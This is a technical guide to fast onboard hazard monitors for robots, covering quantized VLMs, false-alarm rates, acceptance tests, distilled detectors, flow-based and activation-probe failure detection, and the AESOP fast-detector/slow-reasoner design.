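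Pruning methods drop some of the image tokens after the vision encoder has run, so they usually save no encoding time. Most try to keep a varied set of tokens, which may leave out important ones. In an example from *ST-Prune* (2026), a driving VLM answered that there were no risks to the car when either of two older pruning methods was used, although there was a vehicle at the edge of the view. The paper proposes a competing method, so the example may have been chosen because the older ones fail on it. But *Prune2Drive* (2025) reports a similar weakness in its own method, which kept few tokens for an orange bus and three white vehicles because it treats large areas of one colour as redundant. It might also keep few tokens for a hazard such as a slab of wet cement.

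**Lower resolution.** Suppose the delivery robot's camera is 0.6 m above the ground and takes images 1,920 pixels wide with a 90° field of view. A square metre of cement 6 m away is about 160 pixels wide but only 14 high, because the camera views it at a shallow angle. If the software shrinks the image to 480 pixels wide, the cement is 40 pixels wide and about 3 high. A model that easily recognises the cement in the full-size image may not recognise it in the smaller one, where it can look like a thin grey line.

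Measurements with other images show the same trade-off. *Efficient Onboard Vision-Language Inference in UAV-Enabled Low-Altitude Economy Networks via LLM-Enhanced Optimization* (2025) reports that raising the image resolution from 384 to 1,536 pixels increased one VLM's accuracy from 59.63% to 67.96% but cut its speed from 23.8 to 12.6 tokens a second. Shrinking the camera image doesn't always save time, though. *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that some models resize every image to one fixed size, so they produce the same number of tokens from a small image as from a large one. Others, such as Qwen3.5, produce more tokens for larger images, up to a limit.

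Cropping can save tokens without losing detail. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, asked cloud models 601 questions about small objects in large photos. Sending each photo as an overview plus up to nine full-resolution tiles raised the accuracy of Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points. Letting the model choose a region and then look at it closely worked about as well and used roughly 40% as many image tokens, but needed two calls. A robot can skip the first call because its planned path already identifies the region to inspect. It can send the strip of pavement ahead at full resolution and a small overview that shows any barriers or workers nearby.

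Models don't reliably flag images that are too coarse to judge. In about half the cases where shrinking an image had removed the detail they needed, the Claude and Gemini models answered that they couldn't tell. Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in another 43 to 48% of these cases, compared with 5 to 9% for Claude. An engineer can add "unclear" as a third verdict, but can't assume the model will use it when it should.

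*Can't Find Waldo* (2026) reports that adding a white border to an image spread Qwen2-VL-2B's attention over the empty area and made its answers worse, even though the objects in the picture had not changed. If software pads camera images to a square, tests should therefore use the same padding as the robot.

**Faster attention.** Attention is the step in which the model compares tokens with each other, and the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of tokens. FlashAttention does the calculation in small blocks, so the GPU doesn't have to write the full table of comparisons to memory. The result is the same apart from rounding, which makes it one of the safest changes. Linear attention replaces the full set of comparisons with a compact running summary, and a model has to be trained to use it. On the phone and robot chips that Yang and colleagues tested, the time spent rearranging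 data cancelled out linear attention's theoretical speed-up.

### A driving monitor that lost its recall

Runwal and colleagues ran the most direct test of how quantization affects safety judgments, using a driving monitor. They asked Cosmos-Reason1-7B, an NVIDIA model for reasoning about physical scenes, to find hazards in images and videos of roads.

In the video test, the model received five frames covering 5 s and output "Anomaly", "Normal" or "Unknown" in at most three tokens. The clips came from practice material for the hazard perception part of the UK driving test. Of the 246 video windows it classified, 66 contained a hazard.

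| Format | Time per window | Hazards flagged | Normal windows flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.485 s | 51 of 66 (77.3%) | 84 of 180 (46.7%) | 37.8% |
| INT8 | 0.787 s | 50 of 66 (75.8%) | 81 of 180 (45.0%) | 38.2% |
| NF4 | 0.436 s | 7 of 66 (10.6%) | 18 of 180 (10.0%) | 28.0% |

The NF4 version flagged hazards and normal windows at almost the same rate, so an alarm was almost no help in telling whether a hazard was present. It still had the highest accuracy of the three, 68.7%, because most windows were normal and it nearly always answered "Normal". Always answering "Normal" would have scored 73.2%.

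The drop in recall from BF16 to NF4 is far too large to be chance. With 66 hazards, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 66 to 86% for BF16 and 5 to 20% for NF4. BF16 and INT8 differ by only one hazard, which could be chance.

Runwal and colleagues conclude that NF4 must not be used on video, which is sensible for their system, but the video may not have caused the collapse. They also tested NF4 on still images, where it flagged 47.0% of damaged roads with a long, detailed instruction. With a shorter instruction, recall fell to 5.7% with NF4 and 12.5% with INT8. A minimal instruction produced no answers that the parser could read. The video test used more frames, a different instruction and a very short answer, and any of these could have interacted badly with NF4. Shortening the instruction didn't save time on the still images, since NF4 took 0.80 s with the long version and 0.85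 s with the shorter one.

The study's abstract credits NVFP4 and FlashAttention with an inference time of about 500 ms, 50 times faster than an unoptimized FP16 version. But the results tables cover BF16, INT8 and NF4, so they don't show whether NVFP4 preserves recall. On video, BF16 took 0.485 s without quantization and NF4 saved only 49 ms, so most of the claimed speed-up must have come from something other than quantization. All the times come from a desktop RTX 5090, and the same model would be slower on a robot computer such as Thor.

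A new window started only every 2 s, which allows one verdict every 2 s rather than the claimed one or two a second. With BF16, the worst-case delay on the desktop card would be about 2.5 s, just within the example robot's 3.07 s limit if one alarm is enough to stop it. Waiting for a second alarm would raise the delay to 4.5 s. The hazard may also have to be visible in several of the five frames before the model recognises it, which would add to the delay.

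The paper sets targets of at least 80% precision, at least 90% recall and latency of at most 1 s. It says the system meets the precision target, but the 82.8% it cites comes from the NF4 version on still images, where recall was 47.0%. On video, no version came close to 80% precision or reached 90% recall. No tested configuration met both the precision and recall targets, and the paper says the monitor must not be the only safety layer.

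Even 82.8% precision is only about 4 percentage points better than the 79% a monitor would have had by flagging every still image, since 79% of those images showed damaged roads.

### From a false-alarm rate to alarms per minute

A false-alarm rate of 46.7% is easier to judge as a number of alarms:

False alarms per minute = false-alarm rate × verdicts per minute

At one window every 2 s, the monitor gives 30 verdicts a minute, so BF16 would raise about 14 false alarms a minute, INT8 13.5 and NF4 3. If the monitor ran twice a second with the same false-alarm rate, BF16 would raise 56 a minute. Several alarms in a row might cause only one stop, but a robot with this many alarms would hardly move, and a remote assistant would soon stop looking at them.

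Requiring two alarms in a row would still leave too many false alarms. If the errors in successive windows were independent, 21.8% of pairs of normal windows would still produce two alarms, or about 6.5 false alarms a minute. The chance of catching a hazard would fall from 77.3% in one window to 59.7% in both. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because each 5-second window shares 3 seconds with the next, so requiring a second alarm would filter out fewer mistakes than under independence.

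The engineer can use the same formula to set a requirement. A robot that produces two verdicts a second produces 7,200 an hour, so limiting it to one false alarm an hour requires a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.014%, roughly 3,400 times lower than BF16's in this test.

Precision can't replace this calculation, because precision depends on how common hazards are. In the video test, 27% of windows contained a hazard. If only one window in 1,000 did, a monitor with the BF16 version's recall and false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 0.17%, meaning that roughly one alarm in 600 would be correct.

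General-purpose VLMs can have even higher false-alarm rates when the danger depends on distance. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) tested whether models could tell when construction workers were at risk of being struck. In one run, Qwen2.5-VL answered "HAZARD" for 88.2% of images in which the distance made the scene safe. For a monitor giving one verdict every 2 s, that rate would mean about 26 false alarms a minute in safe scenes. Removing the descriptive words from the instruction made the model answer "HAZARD" regardless of the image, but on Runwal and colleagues' still images, a reduced instruction made Cosmos miss most of the damage. An engineer therefore can't predict which kind of error a shorter instruction will cause.

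### Errors that average scores hide

Quantizing the wrong part of a model can make its output unreliable. In *LITE VLA*, Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran a small robot policy on a Raspberry Pi 4 without a GPU. Unquantized, at 32 bits, the policy took about 18 minutes per image. Storing most of the model in the 4-bit format NF4 cut this to about 2 minutes, and the commands remained stable. Quantizing the projection head as well saved another half-minute, but the commands became inconsistent and were sometimes invented. The projection head turns the model's internal values into its output, so errors there affect the commands directly.

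The paper describes this instability without giving an error rate. Its text also gives 11 s per image for the quantized policy, but its comparison table lists that time for a different, unquantized model. At either speed, the policy is far too slow to help with the cement, because the example robot would travel 16 m in 11 s and 180 m in 2 minutes.

A quantized model can get as many answers right as the original but fail on different questions. Rehman and Shafique compared each model's answers to individual questions before and after quantization. The NF4 version of Idefics3 scored 0.4 percentage points higher than the original on a general test. But on 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the picture, it got 257 wrong that the original had got right and corrected only 145 of the original's errors, so its accuracy fell by 1.24 points. NF4 did improve all three models' scores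 on a second test of whether objects were present. If the lost answers all concerned one kind of hazard, a monitor could stop recognising that hazard while its average accuracy fell only slightly.

The effect also depends on the model. When Shin and colleagues quantized only the language model to 4 bits, LLaVA-OV-0.5B's score on a general test fell by 16% on the Orin NX, while Qwen3-VL-2B's rose by 2.8%. They attribute the difference to the greater robustness of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, but this is doubtful because Qwen3-VL-2B uses all its weights. Its unquantized score also differed by 1.9% between the two Orin computers, so much of the improvement may be noise.

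Quantization can make an alarm threshold less reliable even when the answers barely change. A monitor can raise an alarm when the probability it gives to "anomaly" exceeds a set value, but this works only if those probabilities are informative. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) tested the effect of quantization on 100 photos of food that were blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded. Going from FP16 to NF4 reduced Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy only from 90.4% to 88.8%, but the chance that a correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one fell from 95% to 80%. The model also often stopped following the requested answer format, and the share of replies with a readable confidence score fell from 99% to 64%.

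A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family did better at 4 bits than the 2-billion-parameter model did at 16 bits. The larger model had 93.5% accuracy and a 98% chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one. A larger quantized model may therefore be the better choice for a fixed amount of memory. However, the test covered only one model family and photos of meals, and the larger model would take longer to run, so the result is a reason to test both options on hazards.

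Other evidence is mixed. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97% on 100 blurred images in both NF4 and FP16. Blurring lowered the NF4 score from 100% and left the FP16 score unchanged, but the researchers had picked images that the NF4 version answered correctly when sharp, so its score could only fall. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that quantization often made models better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, but worse on images that differed from their training data. It tested models that match images to captions rather than write text, so its results may not apply to a monitor that writes its verdict.

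### An acceptance test for a compressed monitor

Before comparing versions, the engineer should write down the minimum recall, the maximum loss compared with the original model, the maximum number of false alarms per hour and the maximum latency they will accept. Otherwise, they may choose limits that the faster version happens to meet.

The engineer should then test the original and compressed models on the same hazard clips, using the number of frames, image size, cropping, instruction and output limit that the robot will use. The compressed model should run on the robot's computer with its final inference software. If the original doesn't fit there, it can run on a larger machine, because it serves only as a reference for recall. The clips should show each hazard from the distance at which the robot has to recognise it, and the engineer should not have used them to tune the instruction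 or threshold.

An alarm counts only if it comes early enough for the robot to stop. An answer that the parser can't read counts as a miss, unless the robot treats unreadable answers as alarms. In that case, an unreadable answer on normal footage counts as a false alarm. If the monitor uses a probability threshold, the engineer should set it separately for each version, using recordings that aren't in the test, so that both versions have about the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise, a model could appear to keep its recall just because it raises more alarms.

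Suppose the original flags 279 of 300 hazard clips (93.0%) and the 4-bit version flags 271 (90.3%). These totals don't show that the 4-bit version missed 14 hazards the original caught and caught 6 that the original missed. By an exact McNemar test, which Rehman and Shafique also used, chance alone would split 20 changed answers at least this unevenly about 12% of the time, so the difference isn't statistically significant.

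This result doesn't show that the 4-bit version is safe to use. The 95% confidence interval for the change in recall runs from a loss of 5.6 percentage points to a gain of 0.2. If the engineer had decided to accept a loss of at most 2 points, the version fails because the interval includes larger losses. Its recall could also be below 90%, since the interval for recall runs from about 86% to 93%. Testing on more clips might settle both questions.

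These intervals assume that the clips are independent, but ten clips from one drive past the same building site are not. The engineer can allow for this with a bootstrap, which redraws whole recordings at random thousands of times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference each time. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. The engineer should also review the clips of hazards that only the compressed version missed. If most of the 14 show wet cement, the monitor can no longer reliably detect a hazard this robot needs it to catch, whatever its overall recall.

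False alarms need a separate test on ordinary journeys, because hazard clips contain too little normal driving. If the monitor raises no false alarms in 3 hours, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than about one an hour. Showing a rate below one in 10 hours takes about 30 hours without a false alarm.

When a compressed version fails, the engineer can return one part of the model at a time to 16 bits and repeat the test. The projection head is a good place to start, given what happened on the Raspberry Pi. The vision encoder is a good second choice, and it ran faster at 16 bits on both of Shin and colleagues' Orin computers anyway.

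## Replacing the large model with a smaller specialist monitor

If a compressed VLM is still too slow or misses too many hazards, the engineer can replace it with a specialist monitor, a small model built for one monitoring task. Most specialists output a score or a label directly, without the delay of generating text. The small weed detector in *Improving Lightweight Weed Detection via Knowledge Distillation* (2025) takes 21 ms per image on a Jetson Orin Nano. If a cement detector produced ten verdicts a second with a latency of 0.1 s, the example robot could wait for five alarms in a row and still issue the stop command within 0.6 s, which would meet even the 0.73 s deadline at 3 m/s.

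A specialist covers fewer hazards than a large VLM, and which ones it misses depends on how the engineer builds it.

| Method | Data needed | What it can flag | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distil a large VLM's verdicts | Images of normal scenes and hazards, which the VLM labels and people check | The kinds of hazard in the images | New kinds of hazard, and hazards the VLM mislabels |
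| Learn what normal execution looks like | Recordings of successful runs of each task | Motion that differs from those runs | Hazards that don't change the motion |
| Read the policy's internal activations | Successful and failed runs, with the policy's internal values and the time of each failure | Signs that the policy is about to fail | Dangers that don't make the task fail |

### The distillation procedure

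In distillation, the large VLM is the teacher and the small model is the student. The teacher runs only while the engineer prepares the data, so it can be a cloud model that needs 10 s per image. For the delivery robot, the procedure has six steps:

1. Collect images from the robot's own camera, in the places, weather and light in which it will work. Hazards are rare, so the engineer will have to stage some, for example by laying fresh cement on a test pavement.
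2. Have the teacher label every full-size image, using one fixed instruction.
3. Check the labels by hand and correct them.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels.
5. Set the alarm threshold, using recordings that played no part in training.
6. Test the student on kinds of hazard that were absent from its training.

Labelling camera frames with a VLM is cheap. *Offline Semantic Guidance for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation* (Shi, Zhang and Lu, 2026) puts the cost of describing 81,000 frames at about $7. Checking the labels takes more work, but it matters because even strong teacher models miss many failures.

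*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested eleven VLMs on whether they could tell if a simulated robot arm had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid, using 250 images with a violation and 250 without. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was the most accurate. It recognised 95.2% of the safe images but only 56.4% of the violations. Qwen3-VL-8B classified every image as safe, which still gave it 50% accuracy. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6% of the violations but also flagged 64.4% of the safe images.

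Suppose a teacher model with Gemini's error rates labels 10,000 pavement images, of which 500 show a hazard. It flags 282 of the hazards and 456 normal scenes, so most of its hazard labels are wrong. A person could check all 738 flagged images in about two hours, at 10 s each. The other 218 hazards are harder to find because they make up only about one in 42 of the 9,262 images labelled "normal". Checking 500 of these images at random would turn up about 12 hazards, which is enough to estimate how many the teacher misses but not to correct its labels.

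Staged hazards avoid this problem because the engineer already knows the right label. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach for robot arms, altering successful runs to create failures and using VLMs to write the accompanying step-by-step explanations.

The training step shows how a student inherits its teacher's mistakes. The student outputs a probability p that the image shows a hazard, and training adjusts its weights to reduce this loss:

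Loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for a hazard and 0 for a normal scene. If the student gives an image of wet cement a hazard probability of 0.1 and the image is correctly labelled 1, the loss is 2.3, and training pushes the probability up. If the teacher mislabelled the image as 0, the loss is only 0.1, and training pushes the probability further down. Some methods train the student on the teacher's raw output scores instead of yes-or-no labels, as *Real-Time Aerial Fire Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices Using Knowledge Distillation* (2025) does for drones. These scores also show how close a decision was, but they don't help when the teacher gives the wrong answer a high score.

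In the last step, the engineer removes every image of one kind of hazard, such as open manholes, from the training set, then retrains the student and tests it on manholes. This checks whether the student can recognize a kind of hazard it wasn't trained on, and is worth repeating for each other kind. A random split doesn't check this, because images of the same kind of hazard end up in both the training and test sets.

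### Evidence from distilled policies

There is little direct evidence on how well this works for safety verdicts. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare a robot's student monitor with its VLM teacher on both speed and accuracy. The closest evidence comes from distilled policies.

Shi and colleagues used OpenVLA, a robot policy with 7 billion parameters, to train a student model with 158 million. They ran the teacher on simulated tasks, kept only the successful runs, and had a VLM describe the stage of the task in each frame. The student learned from both the teacher's actions and these descriptions. It succeeded in 73.8% of 600 trials, compared with 74.0% for the teacher. When trained without the descriptions, it succeeded in 66.7%. On an RTX 4090 desktop card, the student ran 12.5 times a second and the teacher 3.8 times. The student was 44 times smaller but only 3.3 times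 faster, so an engineer can't predict a student's speed from its size.

The reported accuracy is slightly inflated because one training setting, which controls how much the student learns from images without descriptions, was chosen for each group of tasks using the same trials that measured accuracy. With the setting at 1.0 for all tasks, the paper's per-task results average 72.2%.

The student didn't copy all of its teacher's errors. In one 240-frame recording, OpenVLA's gripper command flipped and reverted 27 times for no visible reason, while the student's did so once. *All-For-One* (2026) also reports a student policy that outperformed its teacher on average across seven tasks. Flickering errors can cancel out in training because nearly identical frames have contradictory labels. But if the teacher always labels wet cement as dry, the labels are consistent and the student learns the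 error.

The teacher's mistakes are also easier to filter out in policy distillation, because the simulator records whether each run succeeded and researchers can discard the failures automatically. Verdict distillation has no comparable way to detect a wrong "normal" verdict on a street scene, so engineers have to check the labels by hand.

A smaller model distilled from a large one may still be too slow if it writes text. *Outcome-Guided Distillation* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter driving VLM distilled from a 78-billion-parameter one. The time per token fell from 455 to 68 ms on two workstation GPUs, while the whole system's driving score fell from 7.639 to 7.240. At 68 ms per token, a 100-token explanation would take 6.8 s. Models that output only labels or boxes also vary in speed. The pedestrian detector in *Lightweight 3D Object Detection via Mamba-Based Knowledge Distillation*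 (2026) runs about three times a second on a legged patrol robot's Orin NX, not counting sensor and control delays.

*Shallow-π* (2026) found that distilling a large policy worked better than training a small one from scratch, but a monitor that answers one narrow question may need only a few hundred hand-labelled images. *DASIP* (2025) trained a small image classifier to rate how difficult a robot's current situation was, using about 300 images per task, which took around 15 minutes to label. It was 81 to 95% accurate, depending on the task, while a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 VLM averaged 54%. The classifier rated difficulty rather than danger, but an engineer who only needs to detect wet cement could try the same approach before setting up a teacher.

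### RC-NF: learning from successful runs

A monitor can also be trained on successful runs only, without examples of failure. *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot arms with a Robot-Conditioned Normalizing Flow, which estimates how probable the objects' recent motion is, given the task and what the arm is doing. The monitor raises an alarm when that probability is too low.

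A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns complicated data into a simple bell-shaped distribution through a series of reversible steps. Suppose the gap between the gripper and a ball at a certain moment in successful runs averages 2 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. A one-step flow would subtract 2 and divide by 0.5, so a gap of 2 cm becomes z = 0 and a gap of 4 cm becomes z = 4. The anomaly score contains z²/2, so this term is 8 higher for the 4 cm gap than for the 2 cm gap. In a conditional flow, the numbers to subtract and divide by depend on other information, such as whether the gripper is closed.

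RC-NF does this for many points at once:

1. SAM2, a model that outlines objects in video, marks the objects involved in the task, and the software samples a grid of points inside each outline.
2. The flow receives the points from the last 12 time steps. Its conditions are the arm's joint positions, the state and pose of the gripper, and a numerical code for the task.
3. The points pass through 12 flow steps. Each step leaves half of the time window unchanged and uses it, with the conditions, to compute a scale γ and a shift β. The other half, x, becomes γx + β. The step is reversible because the unchanged half is still there to recompute γ and β.
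4. The software compares the result, z, with μ, the centre of the distribution for this task.

The anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the probability:

Score = ½‖z − μ‖² − Σ log |det Jᵢ| + constant

Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of flow step i, and its determinant measures how much that step stretches or squeezes the data. Without this term, the network could minimise the score in training by squeezing every input onto μ, and anomalies would then score as low as normal motion.

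Zhou and colleagues set a separate threshold for each task, using two further sets of successful runs. They take the mean score on one set and add the 95th percentile of the other set's deviations from that mean.

RC-NF was trained on 50 successful demonstrations of each of ten simulated tasks, then tested on those tasks. In the test runs, the gripper stayed open when it should have closed, the object slipped out, or the arm took a book to the wrong compartment. The results are AUC values. AUC is the chance that an abnormal moment scores higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. FailDetect is an earlier detector that works directly on image features and the robot's state.

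| Monitor | Gripper open | Object slips | Wrong compartment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-NF | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.968 | 0.931 |
| GPT-5 | 0.914 | 0.894 | 0.490 | 0.850 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.529 | 0.821 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| FailDetect | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.718 |

GPT-5 came close to RC-NF on the gripper and slipping faults without having been trained on these tasks. All three VLMs performed at about chance level when the arm went to the wrong compartment. They had less information than RC-NF, receiving only one 256 × 256 image per second and no joint data. RC-NF had the joint data, and the simulator supplied the objects' locations in the first image, from which SAM2 then tracked them. The VLMs also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Zhou and colleagues ran the VLM requests in parallel to reduce the effect of their delays,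 so the comparison covers only the accuracy of the models' judgments.

Much of RC-NF's accuracy comes from conditioning on the robot's state and the task code. Without the robot's state, the average AUC fell to 0.715. When a gripper stays open and the object doesn't move, the failure shows only in the combination of the robot's state and the object's motion. The task code matters when the same motion is right for one task and wrong for another. When runs to all the compartments were added to the training data, RC-NF performed almost as well as before, but a version without the task code dropped to around 0.6.

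One verdict takes 86.7 ms on an RTX 3090 desktop card. SAM2 accounts for 50 ms and the flow for 30 ms, so a faster flow alone would save little. A robot's onboard computer would probably take longer. On a real arm, the system also needs Gemini 2.5 Pro to locate the objects in the first image, and if Gemini picks the wrong object, RC-NF monitors that one. In the real-world demonstrations, RC-NF reacted when a drawer closed halfway through the task and when someone put the ball back on the table. Zhou and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates for these demonstrations.

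RC-NF would not protect the delivery robot from wet cement, because driving straight along a pavement is normal motion and cement isn't one of the objects in the task. But a general VLM can be worse than a specialist at detecting mechanical faults. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) argues that monitors based on large general models lose a precise understanding of motion over time and may miss subtle mechanical faults.

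### Warning signs in the policy's activations

Activations are the values a neural network computes between its input and its output. A learned policy computes them anyway, so a small model called a probe can read them with almost no extra computation. *SAFE* (2025) found that the activations of vision-language-action policies contain signs of success and failure that carry over between tasks, and trained a detector on those activations.

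*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, June 2026) shows that a monitor can do well on recordings and still be far from usable. Mahato and Ren ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, 100 episodes in all, and repeated them with a black rectangle covering part of the image. The success rate fell from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe to identify the time steps shortly before each failure.

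Within the failed episodes, the probe reached an AUC of 0.972. A score based on how much the policy's actions varied when the image changed slightly reached 0.496, no better than guessing. But with a threshold set on normal images, the probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per episode on those images. The reported figures imply about 380 time steps per episode, so a robot running 20 steps a second would get about ten warnings a minute.

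Much of this follows from the threshold, which was the 95th percentile of the scores of individual time steps. However good the probe is, 5% of steps exceed that threshold, or about 19 per episode, and two in a row trigger a warning. An engineer can instead record the highest score in each successful run and use the 95th percentile of those scores. Then only about one normal run in 20 should raise an alarm, though the probe will also catch fewer failures. Some of the warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA failed 43 of the 100 episodes with normal images.

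The AUC of 0.972 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The test episodes had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the training episodes, so the score may partly reflect the probe's training on similar scenes. When the camera image was shifted instead of partly covered, the probe's AUC fell to 0.689. Mahato and Ren conclude only that the signal separates the steps in hindsight.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tested their probe on tasks that were not in its training data. They trained it only on activations from before each failure, because later activations show what a failed run looks like rather than what leads to it. Gemini labelled when and how each failure happened, working offline from recordings, and labelling all 3,180 runs cost less than $50. The probe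 therefore learned partly from a VLM's judgments, but the researchers didn't compare its accuracy with Gemini's. The probe adds 0.12 ms per policy step on a GPU, or about 0.9 ms on a CPU.

The main measure is the share of failures flagged in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that flags failures no more often than successes scores 20%. On one set of simulated tasks, the probe scored 67.8% on familiar tasks and 39.0% on tasks that required a skill absent from training, such as pushing a button. SAFE scored 62.5% and 30.1%. A simpler detector, which measures how close the activations are to those of earlier failures, scored highest of the nine methods on familiar tasks (71.2%) but second-lowest on new skills (15.9%). On a real robot, the probe scored 47.6% on familiar tasks and 25.8% on new ones, only slightly better than chance.

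Their method for setting the threshold is useful for any specialist monitor. It looks for a threshold that satisfies both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught in time. If the data don't support both, it returns none, and the engineer learns before deployment that the probe isn't good enough. It returned none in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the target. When it returned one, both limits held on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the false-alarm limit held in only 40 to 86% of cases.

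### When a narrower monitor is acceptable

A specialist monitor is a reasonable replacement when the engineer can list the hazards in advance and another safeguard covers the rest. A warehouse robot may meet the same few spills and fallen boxes every week, on floors the operator controls, and have a scanner that stops it when people are in the way. A delivery robot in a city meets hazards nobody listed. Even if it has a detector for cement, it still needs another monitor for burning debris.

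Narrow training doesn't guarantee better accuracy either. Tabbara and colleagues compared one general safety filter, which replaces dangerous actions of a simulated arm, with separate filters for each object to avoid. Using camera images, the general filter let the arm collide in 46% of 50 block-moving runs, compared with 56% for the separate filters. In a wiping task, the general filter's collision rate was higher, at 72% compared with 58%. In a separate test, replacing the objects in the block-moving task with unfamiliar ones raised the general filter's collision rate from 26% to 52%.

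To find out what a student has lost, the engineer should run it and its teacher on the same clips, with labels from people. The pattern of misses points to the cause, as in this invented example:

| Test clips | Teacher's recall | Student's recall | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet cement by day, in the training data | 90% | 88% | The student has learned this hazard |
| Open manholes, absent from training | 85% | 20% | The student covers fewer kinds of hazard |
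| Wet cement at dusk | 15% | 12% | The student has inherited the teacher's blind spot |

An engineer who measured only how often the student agrees with the teacher would miss the problem at dusk, because the two agree on most of those clips. More images labelled by the same teacher wouldn't fix it. The engineer needs correct labels from people or from staged scenes, or a better teacher. The choice of teacher also depends on timing, since Farooq and colleagues found that the VLM that best classifies the current scene does not always warn earliest.

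Low recall on manholes is acceptable if the robot never encounters them, or if another safety layer reliably stops the robot before it reaches one. Otherwise, the engineer can add manholes to the training data, but the monitor may still miss other hazards that aren't in the data. The engineer can also train a small VLM for the task. *I-FailSense* (2025) does this by attaching classifiers to the internal layers of a 3-billion-parameter model. This may preserve more general knowledge, but the monitor is larger and slower.

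The gap can also widen after deployment, when there is snow on the pavement or the city introduces a new kind of barrier. The operator can have the teacher label a sample of each week's recordings offline and ask a person to review the clips where the two models disagree.

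## Pairing a fast onboard detector with a slower reasoner

A robot can combine the speed of a small model with the broader coverage of a large VLM. A small detector checks every image and calls the large model, or reasoner, only when a scene looks unfamiliar. Until the answer arrives, the robot moves so that it can still stop or turn aside.

The detector's task is easier because it doesn't have to determine whether a scene is dangerous. It should flag both the wet cement and a brass band on the pavement. The reasoner then determines that the robot can pass the band but must not cross the cement.

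In 2024, Sinha and colleagues built AESOP, a well-documented system of this kind. Its language models are obsolete, so their accuracy and response times don't show how current models would perform, but an engineer can use the same method with newer models.

### How AESOP recognises an unfamiliar scene

AESOP compares each new scene with a record of the robot's normal operation, which the engineer prepares in advance:

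1. Collect images while the robot works normally.
2. Run an object detector, OWL-ViT, which describes the objects in each image in short phrases.
3. Insert the phrases into a text that also describes the robot and its task.
4. Pass the text through an embedding model, which turns it into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

On the robot, the software turns each new image into a vector e in the same way and compares it with the stored vectors e₁ to e_N. The simplest score is:

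Score = −max over i of (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the stored vectors are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A new scene at (0.6, 0.8) has similarities of 0.6 and 0.96, so its score is −0.96. A scene at (0, 1) has similarities of 0 and 0.6, so its score is −0.6. The second scene scores higher because it is less similar to its closest match in the record.

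The software sets the alert threshold using the stored normal scenes. It scores each scene against all the others, but not against itself, because that would be a perfect match. The threshold is the α quantile of these scores. With α = 0.95 and 1,000 stored scenes, it is the 950th score in ascending order, so 50 of the normal scenes score above it.

If the images come from video, it is safer to leave out whole journeys than single images. When only one image is left out, a nearly identical one from a moment earlier stays in the record, so the threshold comes out too low and the robot raises too many alerts on streets it hasn't visited.

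Sinha and colleagues tested several embedding models on simulated driving images. The anomalies included a stop sign pictured on a billboard and a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. For the last column, they removed every route that had an anomaly from the record.

| Embedding model | Time on AGX Orin | Anomalies flagged | Normal scenes flagged | Normal scenes flagged on new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
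| MPNet, 110 million parameters | 0.028 s | 69% | 5% | – |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.32 s | 95% | 5% | 19% |
| CLIP, which embeds the image directly | – | 86% | 5% | 57% |

MPNet is fast but missed almost a third of the anomalies. Mistral caught nearly all of them but took 11 times as long. CLIP needs no object detector, but it responds to irrelevant changes in appearance, so it flagged more than half of the normal scenes on new routes.

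The MPNet and Mistral results in the table also assume perfect object detection, because the researchers corrected OWL-ViT's errors first. With the uncorrected descriptions, Mistral's accuracy fell from 94% to 70%. The researchers attribute the errors to the artificial look of the simulated images and expect fewer with real images. But on a real street, OWL-ViT could still describe wet cement as "pavement", and the vector for that description would match those of ordinary pavements whichever embedding model the engineer chose.

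On the AGX Orin, object detection takes 0.025 s and MPNet 0.028 s, so together they can check nearly 19 images a second. The whole system, including the planner, can run at about 10 Hz. Querying the reasoners in the cloud took far longer, 3.10 s on average for GPT-3.5 and 18.88 s for GPT-4, both of which wrote out their reasoning. Many newer cloud models still take several seconds to answer a robot.

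### Keeping recovery paths open

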